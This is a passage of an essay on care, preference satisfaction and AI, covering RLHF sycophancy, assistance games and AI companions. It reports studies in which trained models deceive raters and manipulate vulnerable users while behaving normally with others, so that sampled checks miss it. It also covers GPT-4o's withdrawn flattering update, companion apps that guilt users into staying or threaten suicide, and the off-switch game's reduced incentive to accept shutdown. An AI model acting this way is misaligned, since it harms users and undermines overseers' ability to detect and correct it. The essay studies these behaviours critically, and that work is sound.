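Empowerment measures how many outcomes a person can choose among, regardless of how much those outcomes matter. A man who can choose among four television channels has 2 bits. If he can only choose whether to see his daughter, he has 1 bit, though he would give up all the channels for that choice. Some valuable choices also reduce later options, as when a couple adopt a child and can no longer move abroad on a whim. Unlocking a cabinet of poisons would give a toddler more options. To exclude such cases, a designer has to specify which outcomes are worth having, which again requires knowing the person's needs and preferences.

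The measure can also reward dependence. If Ruth's son does whatever she asks with her money, she has a great deal of control as long as he is around. An assistant could raise a person's score by making itself indispensable. To measure future freedom, we would have to calculate what the person could do if the helper left. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang and colleagues also found in simulations that an assistant empowering one person could reduce another person's control over their surroundings.

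A deceived person may have options that she can't use. Suppose Ruth has £40,000 in a savings account, but her son has told her it is empty. She could withdraw the money tomorrow, so the formula counts this among her options, but she won't because she doesn't know the money is there. According to *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*, a commentary, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto treat inaccurate beliefs about reality as a form of disempowerment in their own right. We could repair the formula by counting only what Ruth could deliberately bring about, given what she believes. Her son could then increase her empowerment just by telling her the truth, so helpers who care about a person's future freedom have a reason to be honest whether or not it will please her.

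### When independence isn't the aim

Independence is a poor goal when caring for Kittay's daughter Sesha, who will always need other people, or for a man with a week to live. An emphasis on future freedom may seem to make independence the purpose of care, and Christian invites this objection when he writes that true care must empower people "to no longer need care". Mayeroff's definition of caring as helping someone grow has a similar problem.

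Christian partly answers the objection himself. He accepts that hospice care can't prepare people for self-sufficiency, but thinks it can prepare them, as far as possible, for an experience that is their own. Rogers and colleagues likewise admit that help can't always remove the sense of powerlessness that comes with an incapacitating illness.

Future freedom is better described as one of a person's interests, and its importance depends on the future she has. Ruth may live for another 20 years, so her son has good reason to put up with some grumbling about the lessons. The man with a week to live has no use for lessons. If he asks his sister to deal with the bank, the funeral and the cat, she should leap in and do it, because he may want to spend his last days on something else. She can still let him decide who visits and whether he would rather be drowsy or in pain.

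People who need lifelong care have futures that helpers can make better or worse. Suppose a woman with a profound intellectual disability has always lived with her mother, and only her mother can tell from her face when she is in pain. The mother can't teach her daughter to live alone, but she can introduce her to two or three other people and teach them what her expressions mean. The daughter will be just as dependent as before, but she will no longer depend entirely on someone who will probably die before her.

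## AI systems trained on human approval

The mother who teaches others to read her daughter's face may know what a certain frown means without being able to write down a rule. Engineers have had similar trouble telling machines what people want. They first wrote it down, then had machines infer it from people's behaviour, and later had people judge the results. Christian follows this history and asks how close each method comes to care.

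### From written rewards to human judgments

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to do more of whatever earns a numerical reward. At first, people wrote the reward rule by hand. Christian describes a football-playing program whose designers gave it a fraction of a goal each time it took possession of the ball. It learned to vibrate its paddle against the ball, which counted as taking possession many times a second. Children find such loopholes too. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and she started force-feeding him water.

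Around the turn of the millennium, researchers reversed the problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes a person and infers which reward would explain her behaviour. A Stanford team used this method to train a model helicopter to perform stunts from human pilots' demonstrations. Christian compares the machine to an apprentice and to toddlers of 18 months, who will open a door for an adult whose hands are full. But people can't always demonstrate what they want, especially if they can barely move. The method also assumes that people's behaviour reflects what they want. If a compulsive gambler keeps going back to the casino, the machine will by default help him gamble.

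Most people can't write a formula for a backflip, but they can recognize one. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had a person watch pairs of clips of a simulated robot and pick the one closer to a backflip. After a few hundred choices, which took about an hour, the robot could do backflips. OpenAI soon applied the method to language. Paid workers choose between two replies, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christian says it produces the reply that a focus group would approve of most. If Ana asks such a chatbot about her lump, the answer she gets depends partly on which replies strangers preferred in other people's conversations.

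### How a majority becomes a rule

Engineers usually assume that a rater's choice depends on the difference between the two replies' rewards. If *d* is the reward for reply A minus the reward for reply B, then

*P*(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

This is the logistic function, which gives 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's reward increases relative to the other's. We can work backwards from the raters' choices to the difference in reward: *d* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

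Suppose raters compare two replies to Ana, one telling her not to worry and one accurately warning her to see a doctor, and 70% prefer the reassurance. The reward gap, *d*, is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training pushes the chatbot toward the higher reward, but a penalty for departing from the original model helps prevent nonsense that happens to score well. If the penalty has weight *β*, the best trade-off multiplies the original odds of reassurance by *e*^(*d*/*β*). With a weight of 0.1, the multiplier is *e*^8.47, or about 4,800. A chatbot that originally gave one reassurance for every nine warnings would now give about 530 reassurances for every warning, although 30% of raters preferred the warning.

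That would happen if training on this one comparison were taken to its limit. With a weight of 1, the odds would rise by a factor of only 2.3, and companies also reward other things, such as accuracy. The formula doesn't account for why people voted the way they did, either. A split of 70 to 30 could mean that everyone finds reassurance slightly nicer, or that three raters in ten are doctors who think reassurance could kill her.

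Even raters who are doctors know only what the user has written about her situation. If Ana writes only that she has found a lump and hopes it's nothing, raters can't tell whether it is hard or soft, so neither their ratings nor the reward based on them can depend on the difference. If she adds that it is hard and has been there for two months, a rater who knows what this means will probably prefer the reply that warns her, but one who doesn't may still choose the comforting reply.

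"When Your AIs Deceive You" (Leon Lang and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that when raters see only part of what happens, training can favour systems that make their performance look better than it is. "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in experiments where participants had a few minutes to check a model's answers. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but participants accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

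### A warning and a withdrawn update

Also in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback", they report that some models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with the others. A company checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

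In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The problem was sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to say what pleases the user rather than what is true or useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

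Before the release, the model did well in automated tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users and released the model. So the company used people's approval both to train the model and to check that the training had worked.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Approval training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of it in models that had only learned to predict text, although a later check didn't find it in OpenAI's models of that kind. The paper also cites a comparison of 17 models in which further training to make them helpful assistants amplified sycophancy.

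### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

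Cheng's experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one, so it can't show how much agreement hardened people's positions and how much criticism softened them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot for comparison. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person than those who had talked to the neutral one, and no worse at taking that person's perspective. The two experiments didn't measure the same outcomes, but this result suggests that criticism may explain part of the difference Cheng found.

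Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. In another study, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

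People who wanted to feel understood for ten minutes may have got what they wanted, as a defender of preference satisfaction could say of the majority. But a man who asks whether he owes his sister an apology presumably also wants to know the answer.

### How agreeable current systems are

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined how strongly raters favour agreement by grading replies in three large collections of human comparisons. The last column of the table applies the formula used for Ana, with ties left out and a penalty weight of 0.1, and assumes that a reward model had learned only this preference.

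| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Odds of the more agreeable reply multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | about 35 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers on a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | about 37 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | about 2.7 |

The preference is much weaker than in Ana's example, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, as when the user is right. That counts against the idea that raters simply like flattery. But strong training could still turn a mild preference into a habit, and some worrying cases don't show up in the averages. When users made moral claims that the graders judged invalid, the more agreeable reply had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. So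 it matters a lot who the raters are and what a company asks them.

The Meta team also gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, and the increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference. The models seem to have used the user's profile partly to predict what the user would like to hear, although knowing more about a person ought to help a carer respond to that person's situation.

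In one test from *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) described the same conflict from each side and checked whether a model told both people they weren't at fault. This resembles the test for Ana's helpers, because only the person asking changes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash told both people they weren't at fault in 82% of conflicts through its developer interface, but in 43% through its consumer app.

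By contrast, the other three models were more sycophantic overall in the app than in the developer interface. Across four kinds of social sycophancy, the rates were 82% against 64% for ChatGPT-5.3, 64% against 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 57% against 47% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the behavior counted as sycophancy, such as softening criticism, may be ordinary tact. But most studies use only the developer interface, so they may underestimate how much sycophancy the public encounters.

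Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, the model it replaced, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A chatbot that discourages every plan responds to the user's situation no better than one that praises every plan. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating? (2026)* describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's claim more weight than it deserves, and warns that reducing it could make models less responsive to context in general. Ana's chatbot shouldn't accept her hope that the lump is harmless, but it does have to believe her when she says the lump is hard.

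### Machines that have a reason to ask

The best reply from people who want machines to serve preferences is to stop treating approval as the goal. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, describes what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same score, based on how well the outcome satisfies the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. The machine has to learn them from what the person says and does. Ana's smile would then be evidence about what she wants, and the machine would gain nothing by lying to make her smile.

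Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose an assistant could cancel Ruth's landline. It estimates a 70% chance that she would be glad, worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that she would be upset, worth −10. Cancelling without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks and Ruth answers correctly, it cancels only when she would be glad, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average. If it were already certain of her answer, asking would add nothing.

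This depends on Ruth knowing what is good for her. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction *m* of the time, asking is worth 7 − 10*m*, which is less than 4 once she is wrong more than 30% of the time. The assistant would then do better to cancel the line without asking her. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows the same pattern in a robot that has less reason to let a person switch it off if it expects her to decide badly. The mathematics therefore supports asking Ana what she wants to hear, but it gives less protection to people whose judgment the machine rates as unreliable, and no separate weight to their right to decide.

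Assistance games are also hard to compute, though there has been progress. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used this approach to train an assistant that helps people build in the video game Minecraft, and it reduced the number of actions they needed. But a Minecraft house is easier to judge than a friend's advice, and the builder usually knows what she is trying to build.

### When preferences aren't enough, or won't stay still

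In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even if a machine could learn them perfectly. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and a single score leaves out much of both. People may also have values they can't rank against each other. The paper proposes that AI systems should meet standards that suit their social role and that the people they affect would agree on. We already judge pharmacists by such standards. One who sells a customer two medicines that are dangerous together has failed at her job even if the customer is pleased.

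This would handle Ana's case well, since almost anybody would accept that a health adviser should warn people about hard, fixed lumps. But somebody has to write the standards down, and standards based on a good value can still reward bad replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI system turn values into marking schemes, which another AI system used to grade a small model during training. The scheme for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Across 20 such values, models trained on schemes favouring the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained on schemes favouring its opposite. The effect was small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to show it.

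A harder problem for any preference-based design is that the system can change the preferences. Suppose a man shows an AI system a poem every week and rates its comments out of ten. He always gives honest comments a 6. Flattery embarrasses him a little at first, so he gives it a 5, but he gets used to it and gives it an 8 every week after that. Ten weeks of honest comments would total 60 points and ten weeks of flattery would total 77, although by his original standards the flattery would be worth only 50. A system trained to maximise his total rating would flatter him and change his taste, though nobody intended that.

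Assistance games don't remove this problem, because they usually assume that the person's preferences are fixed. In "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, including the person's earlier and later ones. Each either allowed influence that people would object to or was too cautious to be much use. For example, a rule against changing the poet's taste at all would also stop the system from teaching him to enjoy criticism. As with the old man whose carer talked him out of his walks, it helps to find out whether the poet wants his taste to change.

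### What developers say they want

Companies say they aim for more than approval. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the withdrawal, that it wants ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. It admits that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. Anthropic says it wants Claude to respond with empathy, be honest about its limitations as an AI and consider users' well-being.

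Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, in *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, worry that such statements can be "care-washing", in which caring words disguise conduct that serves the company. They point out that caring for people sometimes means discouraging them from using a product, while companies want them to keep using it. Their essay doesn't show that any particular company is insincere, and a company's motives are harder to check than its products' behaviour.

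After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when users like the model. In October 2025, it also published tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that new standing instructions in the Claude app largely dealt with the problem. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's safety tests, which include user well-being. The companies ran these tests themselves, but a company that only wanted to look caring would have little reason to publish the bad results.

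An app's standing instructions and the information it stores about the user can change what a chatbot says, although Klem and Peters couldn't tell which feature of the apps explained their results. A company that wants to know how its chatbot treats a frightened person like Ana therefore has to test the app she would use, with its instructions and her profile in place.

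## AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that some companies sell as friends, partners or confidants. Suppose Walter, a 71-year-old widower, talks to one every evening. It asks about his day, uses his late wife's name and tells him it's glad he came back. He goes to bed feeling that somebody cares about him.

To care well for Walter, a companion would need both the concern that the swindler lacked for the widow he courted and the kind of knowledge that Marta lacked about her father's condition. Nobody has shown that any companion has such concern, and what it can know about Walter depends on what he types. His feeling of being cared for may do him good, but it doesn't prove that the companion has either.

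### The robot dog

Philosophers argued about artificial companions before chatbots could hold a conversation. *The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) discusses AIBO, a robot dog that Sony advertised as a true companion with real emotions. Some researchers hoped that such robots would comfort lonely older people, but Sparrow thought the plan was misguided and unethical.

Sparrow argues that a real dog can share experiences with its owner and be fond of her, while a robot only imitates fondness. He thinks most of a pet's value depends on that relationship, so an owner can get the same comfort from a robot only if she believes, perhaps unconsciously, that it returns her affection. He also thinks we have a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately, and that companies do wrong if they design robots to encourage this false belief. He compares the robots to a machine that convinces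 bedridden grandparents they are going to dances and ski resorts. He doesn't object to people enjoying a robot dog as a toy, as they might enjoy a television.

Raffaele Rodogno replied in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (2016) by comparing robot pets to fiction. People cry over characters they know are fictional, and we don't usually call them deluded. Walter could be moved by a kind message in the same way. But readers don't change their plans to spare a character's feelings, so the comparison is weaker if he starts hurrying home to avoid disappointing the app.

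In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott doubts that the line between real and artificial psychological capacities will hold up. Sparrow accepts that his own argument would fail if a robot had a real personality, so on this point the two disagree mainly about what machines are or could become.

Walter may also need less of an illusion than the owner of a robot dog. When he writes about his wife's last week in hospital, finding the words may help him even if nobody understands them, as it would in a diary. Sparrow's argument applies better when the app replies that it misses her too.

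### Feeling understood

Psychologists use "perceived responsiveness" to mean a person's sense that someone else understands, values and cares about them. It matters a great deal in close relationships, but it can be wrong. For example, a wife may feel that her husband understands her when he has only learned when to nod.

AI systems are good at making people feel heard. In "AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact" (2024), Yidan Yin and colleagues had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, probably partly because the AI replies offered more emotional support and less practical advice. But people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI, whether or not it did.

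In "Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy" (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues tested whether people find a reply more empathic when they believe a human wrote it. AI wrote all the replies in their nine studies, which had 6,282 participants, but the researchers told some people that a human had written theirs. Those people rated the replies as more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care rather than understanding. The Debrief describes a similar result for closeness. In deep conversations, people felt closer to AI than to human partners, but only while they didn't know it was AI.

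These experiments partly support Sparrow, since people feel less comforted when they know the source. The comfort that remains is harder for him to explain. He could say that people who still feel comforted have an unconscious false belief, but he would need evidence for that belief other than the comfort.

### Less lonely for an evening

The best experimental evidence that AI companions help concerns loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in different ways and measured how lonely they felt before and after.

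| What people did | Number analysed | Average loneliness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| talked to a chatbot presented as AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| talked to the same chatbot, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| talked to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| watched YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot presented as AI reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and the people who used it felt less lonely than they had expected to. The fall in loneliness after watching YouTube could have been chance. The groups were small because half the people recruited failed a comprehension check and were excluded, but the results held when the researchers included them. The second row can't show what presenting the chatbot as a person adds, because only 37% of the people told it was a person believed it, and they may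 have been the ones whose conversations went best.

The chatbot matched 15 minutes with a stranger recruited online, but the experiment didn't compare it with an evening with family. The chatbot also used a language model from the GPT-3 family, which is now very old. A current companion might do better, but the experiment didn't test one.

In a further experiment, people used an AI companion daily for a week. According to a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), each day's use relieved loneliness, but the relief didn't build up from day to day. The review also describes a study in which texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a companion. The human pairs had met briefly in person, and both that meeting and the prospect of another may have helped.

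The main experiment on longer use is "How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use" (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues. They gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. These assignments made little consistent difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable.

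The researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so the trial can't establish that heavy use makes people lonely. Somebody whose friends have just moved away may talk to a chatbot more because she is lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, as De Freitas points out, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT were better or worse than four weeks without it.

### Trying to say goodbye

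*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in short chats on six popular apps and said goodbye 1,200 times in total. In 43% of cases, the app tried to prolong the conversation with one of six emotional tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, such as "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." Others hinted at a secret or a photograph.

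In later controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made them more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

An app can keep a person talking without even pleasing him. A company that counted messages after each goodbye would record an annoyed user as a success. The app's plea to stay is also unrelated to Walter's reasons for leaving, and could appear whether he was going to bed or checking on a smell of gas in the kitchen.

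De Freitas suggests in the 2026 review that guilt appeals work by engaging people's urge to look after others. Walter started using the app for comfort but has ended up comforting it. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, think his concern would make no sense, because existing AI systems have no good of their own for him to promote. If they are right, he resembles the boy who hushed people so that his rock could sleep, although the app, unlike the rock, sends messages that appeal for his care.

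For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that begged for love, claimed to need care and pushed unwanted sexual conversations. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers found many of these people through online forums and public posts, so the study shows that companions can behave this way but not how often they do.

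### When reliance becomes a problem

Many people who rely on an AI companion show no visible harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They looked for signs of overreliance, such as deferring important judgments to the companion or having trouble stopping. At least one sign appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but only 9.8% of users' messages contained one. Evidence of harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

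These figures describe people who donated their chats, who may differ from people who would never share them. Transcripts also show only the harm a user mentions. If a woman loses touch with her sister and never brings it up, the researchers can't count it. Most of the records were also short, so they reveal little about how a relationship develops over a year.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that seemed to come from teenagers. The posts described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and withdrawal from friends. Knowing the companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt or grief. An AI classifier inferred the writers' ages from their writing, and nobody verified those ages. The researchers had also searched for words connected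 with attachment and distress, so the posts can't show what the typical teenager experiences.

These three studies from 2026 describe problems that a loneliness score taken after 15 minutes would miss. None of them was an experiment, so they can't separate the effects of companions from what people were already going through.

### What a companion can know about Walter

Walter types to his AI companion that he is keeping busy. A friend on his doorstep would see that his trousers are loose and that he hasn't opened his post since March. She might also hear from his neighbour that he no longer goes to choir. The companion has only that message, unless he has connected it to something like a camera or his calendar.

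An AI companion may still have evidence that Walter's friend lacks. If Walter wrote to it at four in the morning three nights in a row, an app that remembers past conversations could notice the pattern. He may also tell it things he hides from people. In *All the Lonely People* (Garofalo and Vecchione, 2025), people who use chatbots for company or emotional support say they are relieved not to have to worry about being judged. The old man who hid his falls from the social worker might well mention them to a chatbot, though it couldn't visit his home to check the bath.

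Tracking someone's mood is easier than tracking their situation. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 17,000 chats that users had shared and found that AI companions follow and mimic the user's emotions. This often feels like understanding. But if a user writes cheerfully that he has stopped taking his heart tablets and feels marvellous, a reply that matches his mood is dangerous.

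The companion can partly make up for what it can't see by asking Walter whether he took his tablets, when he last ate a proper meal and whether he went to choir. It can't check his answers with the neighbour, so it should be less confident than a friend who can, and quicker to suggest that he ring his daughter or his doctor. Training a companion on approval could discourage it from asking, because Walter may find the questions tiresome.

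### Two truths in one conversation

In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) focus on what Walter knows about the companion. They define emotional plausibility as the illusion that a system understands one's emotions, and emotional truth as the user's recognition that it isn't sentient. When plausibility outweighs truth, they say, the system spreads "affective misinformation", even if all its factual statements are correct.

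An audit in early 2025 tested six chatbots with ten prompts each. Several features made the systems seem human, including warm phrases, personal names and text that appears gradually, as though somebody were typing. Character.AI and Replika sometimes replied warmly even to messages about violence. The audit didn't examine what users came to believe, so it can't show that any of these features misled people.

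A companion could satisfy Bhat and Long and still fail Walter. It might remind him every evening that it's a program and then falsely tell him that his chest pain is only indigestion. Conversely, Walter might wrongly believe that the companion loves him and still get excellent advice about his chest.

The honest design that Bhat and Long propose may also make companions less comforting, since Rubin's experiments suggest that people find the same words less supportive when they think AI wrote them. Walter may reasonably think honesty is worth that loss. But if he gets the full comfort only when he forgets he is talking to an AI, the company has to choose between his comfort and his understanding, and it shouldn't make that choice for him without telling him.

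### When the conversation changes the person

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user's perception of being in a relationship and treats the question of whether the AI feels anything as largely irrelevant. People have perceived such relationships with very simple programs. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist using a few rules. His secretary had watched him write it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

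A long relationship with an AI companion can change what a person wants. Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to mean how well an AI system behaves within the social and psychological world that it and its user create together. Suppose Walter first uses the app to practise small talk before he goes back to choir. Six months later he finds choir tiring because the other tenors interrupt him and the app never does. If the app now helps him spend his evenings at home, it is giving him what he wants, but he wants this partly because of the time he has spent with the app.

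Kirk and colleagues propose judging such changes by basic psychological needs, including the need for autonomy and for connection with others. This gives designers a standard besides Walter's latest preference, but they would still have to decide how to weigh the two needs when he prefers solitude. An app that nagged him about choir every night would soon be treating the time he spends with it as a medical problem. It would be more respectful for the app to mention once that he used to look forward to Thursdays and ask whether he misses them.

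### When the company changes the companion

In February 2023, Replika's maker removed sexual role-play from the app. Users found that companions they had known for months or years had become cold, like different people. De Freitas's review reports that Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a pet.

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that such cases reveal a third party, the company, in what looks like a relationship between two. Our expectations of friends make sense only if what each friend contributes comes from that friend, and if no outsider can decide how either behaves or replace one of them while the relationship continues. AI companions meet none of these conditions, because the company can rewrite, replace or end them.

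Lange thinks it is wrong, other things being equal, to encourage people to expect friendship under this arrangement. Walter could ask a friend who turned cold why she had changed, and perhaps make up with her. If an update makes the app cold, he can ask it why too, but the system answering him didn't decide on the change and can't reverse it. He is emotionally vulnerable to people at the company who aren't part of the conversation.

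A home-care agency also has power over the people who visit Walter. It can shorten their visits or send someone new, but it can't change a carer's memories and temperament overnight, and she can object, resign or tell him what happened. This comparison doesn't refute Lange's argument, which depends on the company having all of these powers at once.

The power to revise a companion can also protect users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, then withdrew it. Forbidding revisions would prevent companies from repairing dangerous companions. Companies could instead warn people in advance, explain the change and let them take their records elsewhere. Namvarpour and colleagues similarly recommend supporting users when they leave and giving them control over the companion's memory.

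### Who owes Walter an answer?

An AI companion can respond to a person's actual situation in a limited sense. If a user says his chest hurts when he climbs the stairs, its advice should change, and engineers can test whether it does. It can also give reasons when asked. But if he asks why it begged him to stay last night, it may say it was lonely. The real explanation may involve a script, a training target or a manager who wanted longer sessions, and the system may have no access to any of these.

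The company can find out why the companion behaved as it did, so it owes Walter the explanation. It decided how the companion would handle goodbyes, and it can stop the pleas for all users. Lange notes that different companies may supply the model, the memory and the filters. Walter can't be expected to work out which caused the problem, so the company that sold him the companion should answer first and take it up with its suppliers. The companion should still say honestly what it can about itself, even if it can only say that it doesn't know why it acted that way.

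Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, doubt that companies will respond well, because a company that earns money from people's time can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. They call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox. It describes an incentive and doesn't prove what any particular company intends. The farewell experiments suggest that this incentive has a limit, since people became more inclined to leave for good when a companion begged them to stay. But a companion that kept Walter at home more subtly might not provoke him, and its maker would have less reason to change it.

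### People who know it's artificial

An adult may know all this and still want a companion. Garofalo and Vecchione's interviewees often began by saying that they knew the chatbot wasn't real, and then described comfort they couldn't find elsewhere. Kate Darling and Nancy Jecker, whom Lott and Hasselberger discuss, think a one-sided attachment to a machine can be valuable, much as people value pets that give back less than a human friend would. Lott and Hasselberger deny that such an attachment is friendship. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that Walter is wasting his evenings, since an evening can be well spent without friendship, for example on reading.

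This defence seems sound for someone who likes the conversations, knows they are with a machine and has other company. Mill would say that the choice is his because it is his life. If he wants an amusing hour with a machine, he actually gets it, rather than just a false belief that he has.

But Walter needs more than a label that says "AI" to be informed. He should also know whether the app is designed to keep him talking when he tries to leave, what it records, and that an update could change it overnight. Even then, he may be sure that the app feels nothing and still feel guilty about closing it. Muldoon and Parke use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's word "alief" for an automatic reaction that, like this one, conflicts with what a person believes. It would be unfair for a company to write appeals to that guilt and then defend them by pointing out that he knew it was only software.

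Isolation weakens the defence but doesn't defeat it. If nobody visits Walter, the alternative to the app may be the last row of the loneliness table, where people did nothing and felt worse. It would be cruel to take the app away when no visitor will replace it. But his using it doesn't show that he prefers it to people. Some of Garofalo and Vecchione's participants would rather have seen a friend or a therapist but didn't feel able to. Walter's consent also covers only his own choice, so if his son buys him the app and stops visiting, Sparrow's complaint about substituting machines for human contact applies to the son.

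Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, warn against placing all isolated people in a protected category, because someone may be at risk in March, after a bereavement, but not in June. They propose that the system respond to signs in the conversation, such as growing exclusivity or distress when the app is unavailable, and ease off when those signs disappear. This is better than treating Walter as permanently fragile, but the system still won't know that he has stopped answering his daughter's calls unless he mentions it.

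Xu and colleagues make a partial exception for children, because the greatest risk to them may never show in a conversation. A companion could shape what a girl expects of friends before she has had enough friends to compare it with. She may know as well as Walter does that it is a program, but he can judge it against 71 years of experience with other people. Feinberg's idea of an open future gives adults a reason to protect her chance to learn what friendship with people is like, even if she is happy with the app.

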